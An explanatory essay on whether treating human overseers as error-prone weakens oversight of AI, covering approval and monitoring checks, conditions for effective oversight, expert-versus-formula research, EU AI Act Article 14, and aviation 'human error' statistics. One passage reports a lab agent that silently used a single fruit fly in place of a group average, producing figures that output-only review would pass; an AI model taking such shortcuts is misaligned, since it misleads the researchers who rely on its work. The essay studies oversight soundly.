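# Does portraying human overseers as error-prone undermine meaningful oversight of AI?

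## What human oversight is and how to tell whether a human check helps

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring an AI system in use, with the power to approve, correct, override or stop it. Hospitals, welfare offices and lenders rely on it, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The usual reason for oversight is that a person might catch an AI system's mistakes, and the usual objection is that people make mistakes too. They tire, have biases and may read the same file differently from one another. Some of those who design and regulate AI go further and take the error-prone view, which treats human judgement as mainly a source of error and bias, to be limited or removed. Whether this view leads them to weaken human checks on AI, and whether anyone is worse off as a result, depends on what a human check is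 and what it means for one to help.

### The kinds of human check

For example, in January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system built by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The patient talks with the system, and the prescription can be ready at a pharmacy within half an hour, one of the company's founders told Fortune (2026).

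The pilot starts with a physician reviewing the renewals for the first 250 patients before each one goes to a pharmacy, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company. (Fortune gives the figure as 250 renewals for each category of medication, which would require much more checking.) This is approval of each action, because no renewal goes through unless the physician approves it.

For the next 1,000 patients, reviewers check every one of the AI's decisions after the renewals go out. This cannot stop the first harm, but it can repair some of it and prevent a repetition. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI system and can send any of them to a Utah-licensed Doctronic physician. This is oversight by monitoring and interrupting, and the default is now reversed, so the patient gets the drug if the pharmacist does nothing.

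An override is a human decision that replaces what the system recommended or was about to do. For example, a physician overrides an AI system by refusing a renewal it proposed. Overrides also happen where the system only advises. An official who receives a risk score still has to decide the case, but the score may influence how they read the rest of the file.

People in the field often classify these arrangements by where the human stands in relation to a "loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common version: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews performance in aggregate. It describes approval as the strongest check but also the slowest, and one that becomes rubber-stamping under a heavy caseload. Monitoring takes fewer resources, it says,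 but depends on vigilance, which fades, while aggregate review works at any volume but reveals harm to an individual late. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, distrust the metaphor altogether, because "human in the loop" reassures readers without specifying what the human does. They have a point, and plain descriptions (approve, interrupt, override, review afterwards) make it harder to obscure a weak check.

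Not every human check is practical in every setting. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for any person to supervise. Engineers control it with limits set beforehand. AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with many steps, raise a similar difficulty, because a person who had to approve every step might as well do the task themselves.

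Review afterwards also has a weakness: a reviewer who looks only at results will miss a bad method until it gives a bad result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports a case from a computational biology laboratory, where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent skipped the averaging over individual flies and used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the mean, so the figures were within tolerance, and anyone checking only the output would have passed them. The team found the error when they read through the agent's steps.

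### What makes oversight meaningful

Oversight is meaningful when the person has the knowledge, time, authority and motive to change the outcome. Otherwise it is nominal, and the system's output would go through no matter who had the job, even if they had a button to press.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power, meaning they can do something that would avert the harm. A disconnected stop button does not give them this power. They need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge to see the risk and to know which action would deal with it. They need self-control, which a person may lose through exhaustion or because the job is too dull to hold a normal person's attention. They also need fitting intentions, meaning they must want to reduce the risk. Time is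 not a separate condition because it affects whether the others are met. Having only a few seconds per case can deprive a reviewer of both the knowledge and the chance to act.

The more recent framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns these conditions into things an organisation can check. It divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring works only if the relevant signs reach the overseer, who must then notice them and read them correctly. Intervention works only if the overseer is able to act and a suitable action exists at that moment. One of the paper's examples is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who overrules the tool on one patient is overseeing it in real time. A designer who sees its accuracy drift over many patients and retrains it is overseeing it at the system level, and a compliance officer who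 enforces the hospital's legal and contractual duties adds another layer. The radiologist, however skilled, may be unable to do anything about a fault that shows up only across thousands of scans.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes cases where these conditions were not met. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but they had too many clients and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices. Staff had the formal power to check each notice and, according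 to the EDPS, understood enough to do so. But management rewarded staff for the number of notices, so they often processed them without proper review, and the harm to claimants was widespread.

Neither case proves that human oversight does not work. The Polish advisers lacked authority and the Australian staff lacked a motive, so neither case is much evidence of how well people judge when they have both.

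The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, which makes meaningful oversight helpful by definition. It is safer to define it by its conditions and then measure whether it helped. Sterz and colleagues add that effectiveness comes in degrees, and that how much is enough depends on the setting.

### The error-prone view and the three claims inside the question

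In the talk *Humans Out of the Loop*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2026) defends a strong form of the error-prone view, that "humans are bad at overseeing AI". His argument concerns systems that advise a human decision-maker. He holds that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow the AI's advice least when it would help them most. He concludes that decision-makers who know this should commit in advance to defer to the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast, and that others may impose this commitment if they refuse. Himmelreich limits the conclusion to some situations. This limit matters because his premise is about a particular misjudgement, not human judgement in general.

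One can accept that people make many errors without concluding that they should be replaced as overseers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI erodes the skills an overseer needs, yet they recommend designing agents around the overseer's needs. An older engineering tradition, which *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) summarises, treats human error as a result of how the whole system is built. This includes automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output, or its silence, in place of one's own checking. Those who would replace human overseers and those who would keep them disagree mainly about whether the errors would persist under better conditions, and about what would replace the people.

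Whether portraying overseers as error-prone undermines oversight is therefore several questions at once. For the answer to be a full yes, each of these claims would have to hold:

1. The usual evidence makes people look worse as overseers than they are.
2. Designers who hold that picture weaken human checks.
3. The weakened checks do worse than the available alternatives.

Whether people deserve their reputation for error is a separate question from whether replacing them improves oversight. People might be better overseers than their reputation suggests and still do worse than a cheap automatic check. Even if the reputation is deserved, designers might replace a poor human check with a worse one.

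They also call for different evidence. Whether people look worse than they are depends on how researchers measured them. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, imagines a hospital system called DocBot that is right in 90% of cases, while doctors are right in 80%, and asks how often such doctors could tell its good answers from its bad ones. The question is fair, but the two percentages are not enough to answer it. Doctors who replaced every answer with their own would lower accuracy to 80%, but an overseer steps in only sometimes, and may do so because of private information, meaning facts about a case that the human has and the system lacks, such as a patient's remark that she stopped taking her tablets last month.

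The claim about designers is causal and probably the hardest to establish. A company may drop a human check because it thinks poorly of people, or because checks are slow and customers dislike them. Passi and Singh blame the market, which they say rewards seamless completion of tasks over work that a user can inspect. If they are right, some designers who think highly of human judgement would still build weak checks.

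The claim about alternatives needs a way of keeping score.

### Counting what a check adds

When a person overrides a system, two outcomes matter most. In a correction, the human turns a wrong output into a right one. In a spoiled decision, the human turns a right output into a wrong one. (Some overrides replace one wrong answer with another. These use up time and fix nothing.) The value of a check, compared with accepting every output as it comes, is then:

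net value = (share of corrections × harm avoided) − (share of spoiled decisions × harm caused) − cost of review

The shares are fractions of all outputs, the harms are per case, and the cost of review is per output.

In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer overrides 40 outputs, correcting 15 errors and changing 25 correct outputs to wrong ones. The number of errors rises to 60 (50 − 15 + 25), so accuracy falls from 95% to 94%. A study that reported only accuracy would record that the human made things worse.

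Now suppose that a missed error does five times as much harm as a spoiled decision. This could be so where the system clears patients as healthy and the reviewer's typical mistake is to send a healthy one for a second test. The corrections prevent 15 × 5 = 75 units of harm and the spoiled decisions cause 25, so the net benefit is 50 units, or 0.05 units per output. The check is worth having as long as a single review costs less than that. Leaving out the cost of review, the check breaks even when a missed error is 25/15, or about 1.7, times as bad as a spoiled decision. If the harms are reversed, so that a spoiled decision is five times as bad as a missed error, the same 40 overrides clearly do more harm than good.

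Simpler rules can hide this. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule that sends an item to a human only if q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the probability that the system's output is correct, r the probability of an error remaining after review, c the cost of the review and L the loss from an error. With the invented figures, q is 0.95 and r is 0.06. Even if c were zero, the right-hand side would be 0.94, so the item would not be sent for review. The algebra is correct, but it uses the same L for every kind of error. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives misses and false alarms separate costs and counts the reviewer's own mistakes. When there is time to review only some cases, its rule picks those with the largest expected saving and stops when the saving reaches zero.

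How to weigh the harm of wrongly overruling a machine against the harm of wrongly trusting it is partly a political choice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that Article 14 may reflect a decision to accept some human error for the sake of human autonomy, which would mean preferring overseers who correct too much over those who correct too little. Someone who weighs the two harms equally will reach a different conclusion from the same data about whether a human check helps.

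Whether a human check helps also depends on how accurate the system is. The hypothetical reviewer catches 30% of the wrong outputs and spoils about 2.6% of the right ones. If the same reviewer checked a better system, with 10 wrong outputs in 1,000, those rates would yield 3 corrections and about 26 spoiled decisions. At the five-to-one ratio, the check would save 15 units and lose about 26. A result from one system, good or bad, therefore doesn't carry over to the next model without a new count.

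Reviewing an AI's work can also take a lot of effort. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user who wanted to know how they reached the answer would have had to read 7,230 words. Review is even harder when errors are rare, because reviewers must work through output that is nearly always right. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports research in which the pay needed to keep reviewers attentive rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

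Skipping review is sometimes the right decision, but that decision also requires counting errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) examines a pipeline in which one AI model drafted briefs and another reviewed them. It reports no natural errors in 140 drafts, while the pipeline cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as giving the work to a single model, Sonnet. As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends about 3/q error-free audits before declaring review unnecessary, where q is the error rate below which skipping it is acceptable. For a tolerable rate of 1%, that means about 300 audits without a single error. The same calculation applies when the reviewer is human.

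The formula compares a check with no check, but the real choice is often between that check and another option. Suppose an automatic checker, run on the same 1,000 outputs, would correct 10 decisions and spoil 5. If a correction is worth five times what a spoiled decision loses, the automatic checker is worth 45 units before costs, compared with 50 for the human reviewer. The human reviewer is then the better choice only if reviewing the whole batch costs less than 5 units more than checking it automatically. The alternative could also be a second person, a better model or a human working without the AI. No option is perfect, so evidence that reviewers miss or add errors does not by itself show that any available alternative would do better.

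Utah's first figures on AI prescription renewals are not enough to tell whether physician review helped patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physicians, who work for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small. In every 100 cases, the physicians disagreed with a proposed renewal about six or seven times. The agreement rate doesn't show whether those disagreements corrected errors, some of which may have caused serious harm, or denied patients drugs they needed. It also doesn't show what would have happened to the same patients without the pilot. Given Utah's shortage of providers, some may have had no renewal at all.

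## How arguments and laws about AI use human error

Much of the case for trusting algorithms over people goes back to a question psychologists asked long before AI was in common use. Given a file of facts about a person, does an expert or a formula better predict what that person will do? Psychologists call the expert's method clinical prediction and the formula's statistical (or mechanical) prediction.

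### Experts against formulas

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison back to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. For each of 3,000 parolees, the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, were in the parolee's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

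By 1954, when Meehl published his book, there were about 20 such comparisons. The formula equalled or beat the experts in all of them, although Meehl at first scored one for the experts because of statistics that turned out to be inflated. Grove later led a review of 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour, including diagnoses, parole violations and success in training. It counted a study for one side only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as a hit rate of 60% against 50%. By this rule, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly even, and 8 favoured the experts. The experts' training and experience made little difference. The full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formula's average advantage at about 10% and found that it won by a substantial margin in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending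 on the analysis.

The result is harder to dismiss because in most of the studies the experts had everything the formula used plus other information, and the formula never had more. In 1943, for example, Sarbin compared how well college counsellors and an equation predicted students' first-year grades. The equation used an aptitude score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both, along with further test results, an eight-page form and an interview. They predicted women's grades as well as the equation did, but were worse at predicting men's. This is a difficulty for anyone who defends human overseers on the grounds that they have private information, because extra information is of little use to someone who weighs it badly.

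Still, these studies compared an expert with a formula, whereas an overseer checks a formula's output and sometimes changes it. A clinician who is less accurate than the formula across all cases may still improve on it if she overrides it only in the few cases where she knows something important that it lacks. Grove and Meehl dismissed practitioners who said they used both methods, since anyone with a file must still combine the facts somehow, but selective overriding is an intermediate option. The review could not have detected such an improvement. It even left out comparisons in which the clinicians could decline to predict while the formula had to predict every case. Excluding them was the right way to keep the comparison fair, but choosing when to intervene is a large part of oversight.

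The formulas also depended on people. In 1941 Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Among patients who went into remission, the scale predicted the outcome correctly for 90%, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff. But people rated its 30 variables from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, and some of the ratings required a lot of interpretation. The psychiatrists' weakness seems to have been in combining observations, which is a narrower failing than poor judgement in general.

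### The case for relying less on people

Legal writers have turned this research, and later work on human bias, into arguments about policy. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), call the most common one the "Awful Human Argument". It holds that people decide so badly that machines can do better. Their examples include the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who emphasises "noise", or unwanted variation between judgements. If two officials would treat the same claimant differently, the outcome depends partly on which official handles the case. An algorithm that gives the same answer to the same file removes this unfairness, even if it is no more accurate on average. Sunstein adds that algorithms don't use mental shortcuts and so can avoid cognitive biases (though psychologists dispute how far such shortcuts are errors).

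Solove and Matsumi reply that machines decide differently from people, so a machine's decision is not a human decision with the bias removed. They argue that algorithms favour whatever is easy to count, because they need facts in a form they can process, and that they cannot make the moral and emotional judgements that decisions about people require. This is not a very strong objection to statistical prediction, because the clinicians in Grove's review had a good deal of unquantified information and it rarely made their predictions more accurate than the statistical ones. It is a better objection to handing over the whole decision. A formula may predict who will reoffend more accurately than a parole board, but somebody still has to choose how much risk justifies keeping a person in prison, because that choice is not a prediction.

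Solove and Matsumi are just as sceptical of the "Better Together Argument", which holds that people decide better with an algorithm's help. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that the sentencing judge had used COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending from statistics about other people. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge because it thought the tool gave the judge "more complete information". This reasoning assumes that the judge will give the score the right weight. Solove and Matsumi doubt that, since people often review algorithmic output badly. So although they are the leading critics of the Awful Human Argument, they accept much of its premise.

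Woods's *Robophobia* is about the opposite prejudice, a bias against machines. Woods argues that an algorithm should be judged by whether it outperforms the current method, and he thinks people routinely apply a much harsher test. In 2018 the governor of Arizona shut down Uber's self-driving programme after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. That year 1,010 people died in Arizona in crashes involving human drivers, and the governor changed no policy in response. Woods also cites medical studies in which patients would pay more for a human provider, even after researchers told them that the human was less effective. If a machine really is safer, more people die each year that its adoption is delayed, and they are much less visible than the victim of a self-driving car. Anyone who wants to keep a human in charge for the sake of caution should have an answer to this argument.

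Woods accepts that badly designed algorithms can entrench discrimination, that people sometimes rely on machines too much, and that some patients may do better with a doctor who treats them warmly. But his main statistic on road safety does not support removing overseers. Tesla reported one accident or "crash-like event" for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous technology switched on, compared with one crash per 492,000 miles on US roads generally. Those Teslas had a human driver who was supposed to be supervising. Tesla compiled its own figure, but if the comparison is fair, it favours automation with a human overseer over a human driving alone.

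The argument that bears most directly on oversight comes from Zhang's *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025). Zhang draws on the economist Harold Demsetz, who in 1969 criticised the "nirvana approach" to policy, in which people compare a real arrangement with an ideal one and conclude from the gap that the real one is inefficient. Zhang argues that some supporters of human oversight reason similarly when they conclude that a person should supervise AI because it is unreliable, without asking whether the person would improve the outcome. A sound proposal would also count the cost of supervision and plan for supervisors who get distracted.

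The logic is sound, but Zhang's evidence that human involvement makes things worse is much weaker. One example is Google's chatbot Gemini, which produced images of a female pope and black Vikings after training meant to make it more accurate and inclusive. Google made a mistake in how it trained the model, and no overseer spoiled a correct output. Zhang also cites Ben Green, a critic of oversight policies, as finding that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green was describing an assumption that he goes on to attack.

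Zhang's test applies equally to arguments for removing people. Sunstein places his hopes in "properly constructed algorithms", and comparing those with ordinary officials is also a nirvana comparison, because it sets an ideal against a real alternative. Zhang also repeats a list of causes of algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human's judgement even when an algorithm's is better. One is the belief that some experts have knowledge that algorithms are unlikely to have or use. This belief is sometimes true, so a reviewer who acts on it isn't necessarily biased.

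### Making the algorithm's users prove their case

Green (2022) takes a bleaker view of overseers than Woods or Zhang do and reaches a quite different conclusion. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty of them, all passed or proposed legislation, restrict only decisions made "solely" by automated means. A government can get around such a rule by having an employee sign off on each decision. Green also reviews the research on how people interact with algorithms and concludes that overseers cannot reliably do any of the jobs these policies give them.

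Green worries that the presence of human overseers makes bad algorithms look acceptable. A welfare agency can justify adopting a faulty tool by saying that a caseworker will catch its mistakes, and then blame the caseworker for missing them. Rather than removing the overseers, Green proposes "institutional oversight", which has two stages. First, before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why it is suitable, and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. If the tool is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, the agency could not use it even with a person in charge. The agency would then publish its case, and could not go ahead until the public had reviewed and approved it.

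Poland's employment service, with its overloaded advisers, would have struggled to pass this test. Woods would object to Green that while an agency gathers evidence and waits for approval, its staff keep deciding cases in the old way, with whatever errors and prejudices they have, and nobody requires the agency to justify that. A fair version of Green's procedure would also require evidence about the existing process. Green and Zhang agree that nobody should assume a human check works, but Zhang puts the burden of proof on those who want to add the check, while Green puts it on those who want to introduce the algorithm.

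Distrust of overseers can also be a reason to have other people check them. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) takes this idea from democratic theory. Democracies limit terms of office and let courts review official decisions because officeholders may be incompetent or self-interested, and these precautions are part of why citizens can reasonably trust the system. Laux would apply similar precautions to overseers, who would give reasons for their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively and answer to courts. These measures take time and money, so they suit decisions about benefits or parole better than those of a system that acts thousands of times a day.

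### What European law does with fallible overseers

The European Union's AI Act keeps human overseers and tries to prepare them for their own weaknesses. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, override it, and stop the systems safely. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the Act guards against one person's error by barring anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

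Laux reports that in 2023 the European Parliament proposed that people should not interfere with a system where this would increase the risks or harm its performance. This would have put a version of the error-prone view into the Act, but the final article has no such clause. The clause would have been hard to obey, because an overseer deciding whether to press the stop button often cannot know whether stopping will make things worse.

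Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. This is odd, since overseers can also err by distrusting a good system, and a law that guards only against overreliance may encourage that distrust. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. The phrase was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. A Parliament opinion mentioned experiments in which people came to trust AI over their own judgement, and warned that putting a human in the loop would not always be feasible, but the Act's recitals do not repeat the point. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that making overseers aware of the bias is enough. The rule applies to providers, who control the interface and the instructions, but the organisation using the system controls workload and training, which also affect overreliance. A provider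 might decide that a warning in the manual is sufficient. If something goes wrong, it will be difficult to prove that automation bias was the cause, because a bias is rarely evident from a single bad decision.

EU law has been firmer about human involvement that is mostly nominal. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that this restriction can apply even where a person has the power to decide otherwise, if the decision rests decisively on an automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could satisfy Article 14 and still be making automated decisions under the data protection rules. This partly closes the gap that worried Green.

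The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the paper that describes the Polish and Australian cases, rejects several assumptions about operators, including that they know what to do, are able to do it, mean well and have the authority to act. In the Basque Country, judges and police used a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner, but reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its output. In England in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Most of these problems come from how the job is set up rather than from the overseers themselves, so the paper recommends that organisations give overseers enough time, decent working conditions and protection from punishment when they override a system.

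Another of the paper's examples is weaker. In 2017 police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending, and officers frequently followed its recommendations. The EDPS presents this as a classic case of automation bias. But officers would also often follow a tool that was usually right, so frequent agreement is not enough to show that they had stopped thinking for themselves. A regulator that treats agreement as bias makes overseers look worse than the evidence warrants, even when it is trying to help them.

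As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply, so nobody can say from experience whether it improves oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, applies the article from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, or used as a safety component of one, it applies from 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

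### Stated reasons and actual causes

The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards, slow progress in setting up national authorities, and a heavier compliance burden than expected. So the EU postponed its main legal requirement for human oversight of AI without arguing that overseers are unreliable. Lobbying or competition with other countries may have mattered too, but the text of a law is unlikely to show that.

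The same caution applies to the academic arguments, since a company can cite them when it removes a check to save money. Statements from AI companies, such as Anthropic's published reasons for replacing approval prompts in its coding agent, are more direct evidence of why a company made a decision, but companies choose which reasons to publish.

Green, Laux and the EDPS all believe that overseers are unreliable, and all three want stricter conditions on the use of algorithms, so a low opinion of overseers does not have to lead to weaker checks. Whether it usually does among the people who build these systems is an empirical question. One way to test it would be to give some designers a summary of human error rates, give others a summary of errors that people caught, and compare the checks they build.

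## Accident records and the label "operator error"

The view that humans are error-prone draws on accident records as well as on comparisons between experts and formulas. Holbrook (2020), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Recognizing and Understanding Human Contributions to Aviation Safety*, reports that analysts implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, and that people have used this figure to justify plans for aviation with a much smaller role for human operators, or none. Holbrook, a NASA researcher, considers this a serious risk because hardly anyone collects data on the accidents that people prevent. If he is right, a statistic about error has already influenced how much human oversight planners want to keep, so it matters where the statistic comes from.

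### How an accident becomes "human error"

After a crash, investigators reconstruct the sequence of events and list the causes and contributing factors, usually several. Other analysts later sort hundreds of these reports into categories. They count an accident under "human error" if its list includes at least one operator error, the investigators' label for a front-line person's action that contributed to the accident. A mechanic's or supervisor's mistake may count too. The same accident can also be counted under weather or design, so if 80% of accidents involve human error, other factors can still contribute to more than 20%.

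NASA researchers usually put the share of civil and military aviation accidents attributed to human error at 70% to 80%. In *State of science*, a review of research on human error, Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) give a range of 50% to 90% across safety-critical industries and say it is "no surprise" that such figures are used to justify replacing people with automation. They also cite the US road safety agency, which assigns 94% of crashes to the driver. Others have reported this as human error causing 94% of serious accidents, but the agency was recording the last failure before each crash, and the driver is nearly always the last to act.

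Hindsight makes front-line mistakes easier to find. An investigator knows how the flight ended and can pick out the one warning that mattered, but the crew received it among many others and had to guess which mattered. Read and colleagues trace the remedy to the economist Herbert Simon, who proposed in the 1950s that a decision should be judged by what the person making it knew, wanted and could do. By this standard, an action can have been reasonable even if it contributed to a crash.

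The label also depends on where the inquiry stops. During the Second World War, pilots landing the Boeing B-17 bomber kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to retract the flaps. Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist with the US Army Air Force, noticed that the two controls were identical, sat next to each other and were used one after the other. He put a rubber wheel on the landing gear lever and a wedge on the flap lever, and according to Read and colleagues the errors virtually disappeared. "Pilot error" would have been an accurate finding, but an inquiry that stopped there would have missed the design error that Chapanis fixed.

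Tracing causes back this way has no obvious end, since the designer had a manager and the manager had a budget. *People are the weak link in the system* (Barshi, 2023), a set of NASA slides that argues against its own title, concludes that human limitations account for 100% of accidents, because people also design, build and maintain the aircraft. On that reading, the 80% figure shows how often investigators list a mistake by someone near the scene, but it doesn't measure how people compare with machines, because machine failures also come from human mistakes.

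The safety researcher Sidney Dekker distinguishes an "old view" of human error from a "new view". In the old view, the system is basically safe and unreliable people cause its accidents, so safety comes from restricting them. In the new view, an error is a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the system, so an inquiry should start with the error rather than end there. The new view is good advice about where to look next, but it doesn't show that front-line people are blameless, and applied without limit it could explain away any mistake. Chapanis's levers suggest a fairer test: change the conditions, keep the same people and see whether the errors stop.

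### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of what happens when a designer accepts the old view and tries to get rid of the operator. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied control rooms in process industries such as chemicals, where computers were taking over routine work and operators stayed on for emergencies.

Bainbridge saw two ironies in trying to eliminate an operator as "unreliable and inefficient". One is that designers' errors can also be a major source of operating problems. Automation replaces some of the operators' errors with designers' errors, which are harder to see. She noted that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish, because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others and people disagree about where an error originated. So in 1983 there was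 already no figure for designers' errors to compare with the 80%.

The other irony is that the designer leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, and often nobody has thought about how to support the person doing them. Typically the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

Citing vigilance studies from the 1950s, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken.

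Taking over is hard because the operator has had no time to prepare. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who responds to an alarm can't do this, may be out of practice, and faces a plant that is probably behaving abnormally. That person needs to be more skilled than the average operator, but the job gives them fewer chances to develop that skill.

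Bainbridge also saw a logical problem in installing a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asking the operator to check those decisions. She called this "an impossible task", since a person whose judgement isn't good enough to make the decisions can't be expected to know which ones to accept. That is a little too strong, because checking can be easier than deciding. A passenger who couldn't land an aircraft can still tell that it is diving. Bainbridge partly allowed for this when she said that an operator can judge at a more general level whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. How much this helps depends on whether people can notice the kinds of errors the system makes.

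In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge recommended better design and more operator practice rather than less automation. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. For slower failures, she recommended simulator practice or a short period of manual control in every shift. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can fix it. Her paper is mostly argument supported by small studies, so it does not establish how often these problems occur. It does show how the view of operators as error-prone can reinforce itself. Designers who distrust operators give them a job that people do badly, and the resulting errors seem to justify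 the distrust.

### Counting the flights that went well

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, traces the problem to the definition of safety. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, sets out his two definitions. Under Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. Investigators look for the causes of failures and remove them, and see people mainly as a hazard. Under Safety-II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right, and people are the resource that lets it cope with varying conditions. If an operation fails once in 10,000 times, investigators using Safety-I study the one failure, while those using Safety-II also study how people managed the other 9,999. The white paper recommends that organisations combine the two approaches.

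Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, give an example from research on operating theatres. When a hospital introduced new equipment for monitoring heart patients, staff found that they could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure on its displays. So before each operation they connected the sensors in a particular order, labelled and zeroed the channels, and called up a specific window. They came to call the result the "normal" screen. An accident database would contain none of this work, because nothing went wrong.

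Barshi tries to estimate the number of missing successes, using a thought experiment from an earlier presentation by Holbrook. The thought experiment combines three figures. Commercial jets worldwide had 388 accidents in 244 million departures between 2007 and 2016. Human error is implicated in 80% of accidents. Pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights, according to a 2013 report by US government and industry experts.

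| | No accident | Accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to human intervention | 48,799,922 | 310 | 48,800,232 |
| Not attributed to human intervention | 195,199,690 | 78 | 195,199,768 |
| Total | 243,999,612 | 388 | 244,000,000 |

Someone who reads only accident reports sees the 310 and never the 48.8 million. But the 48.8 million is not a count of averted accidents. Many malfunctions are minor, and the aircraft would have landed safely if the pilots had ignored them. The useful question is how many would have to be serious before the pilots came out ahead:

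48,799,922 ÷ 310 ≈ 157,000

If more than about one in 157,000 of these interventions averted an accident, pilots prevented more accidents than human error was implicated in. At one in 10,000, they would have prevented about 4,900. At one in a million, they would have prevented only 49, fewer than human error was implicated in. Nobody has measured the true share. A share as low as one in 157,000 would be surprising, but that judgment is a guess about how dangerous ordinary malfunctions are.

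The result does not depend much on the exact inputs, although they come from different populations. The 80% figure also covers military flying and is the top of its range. With 70%, the threshold becomes about one in 180,000. If pilots managed malfunctions on only 2% of flights instead of 20%, the threshold would be about one in 16,000, which is still low.

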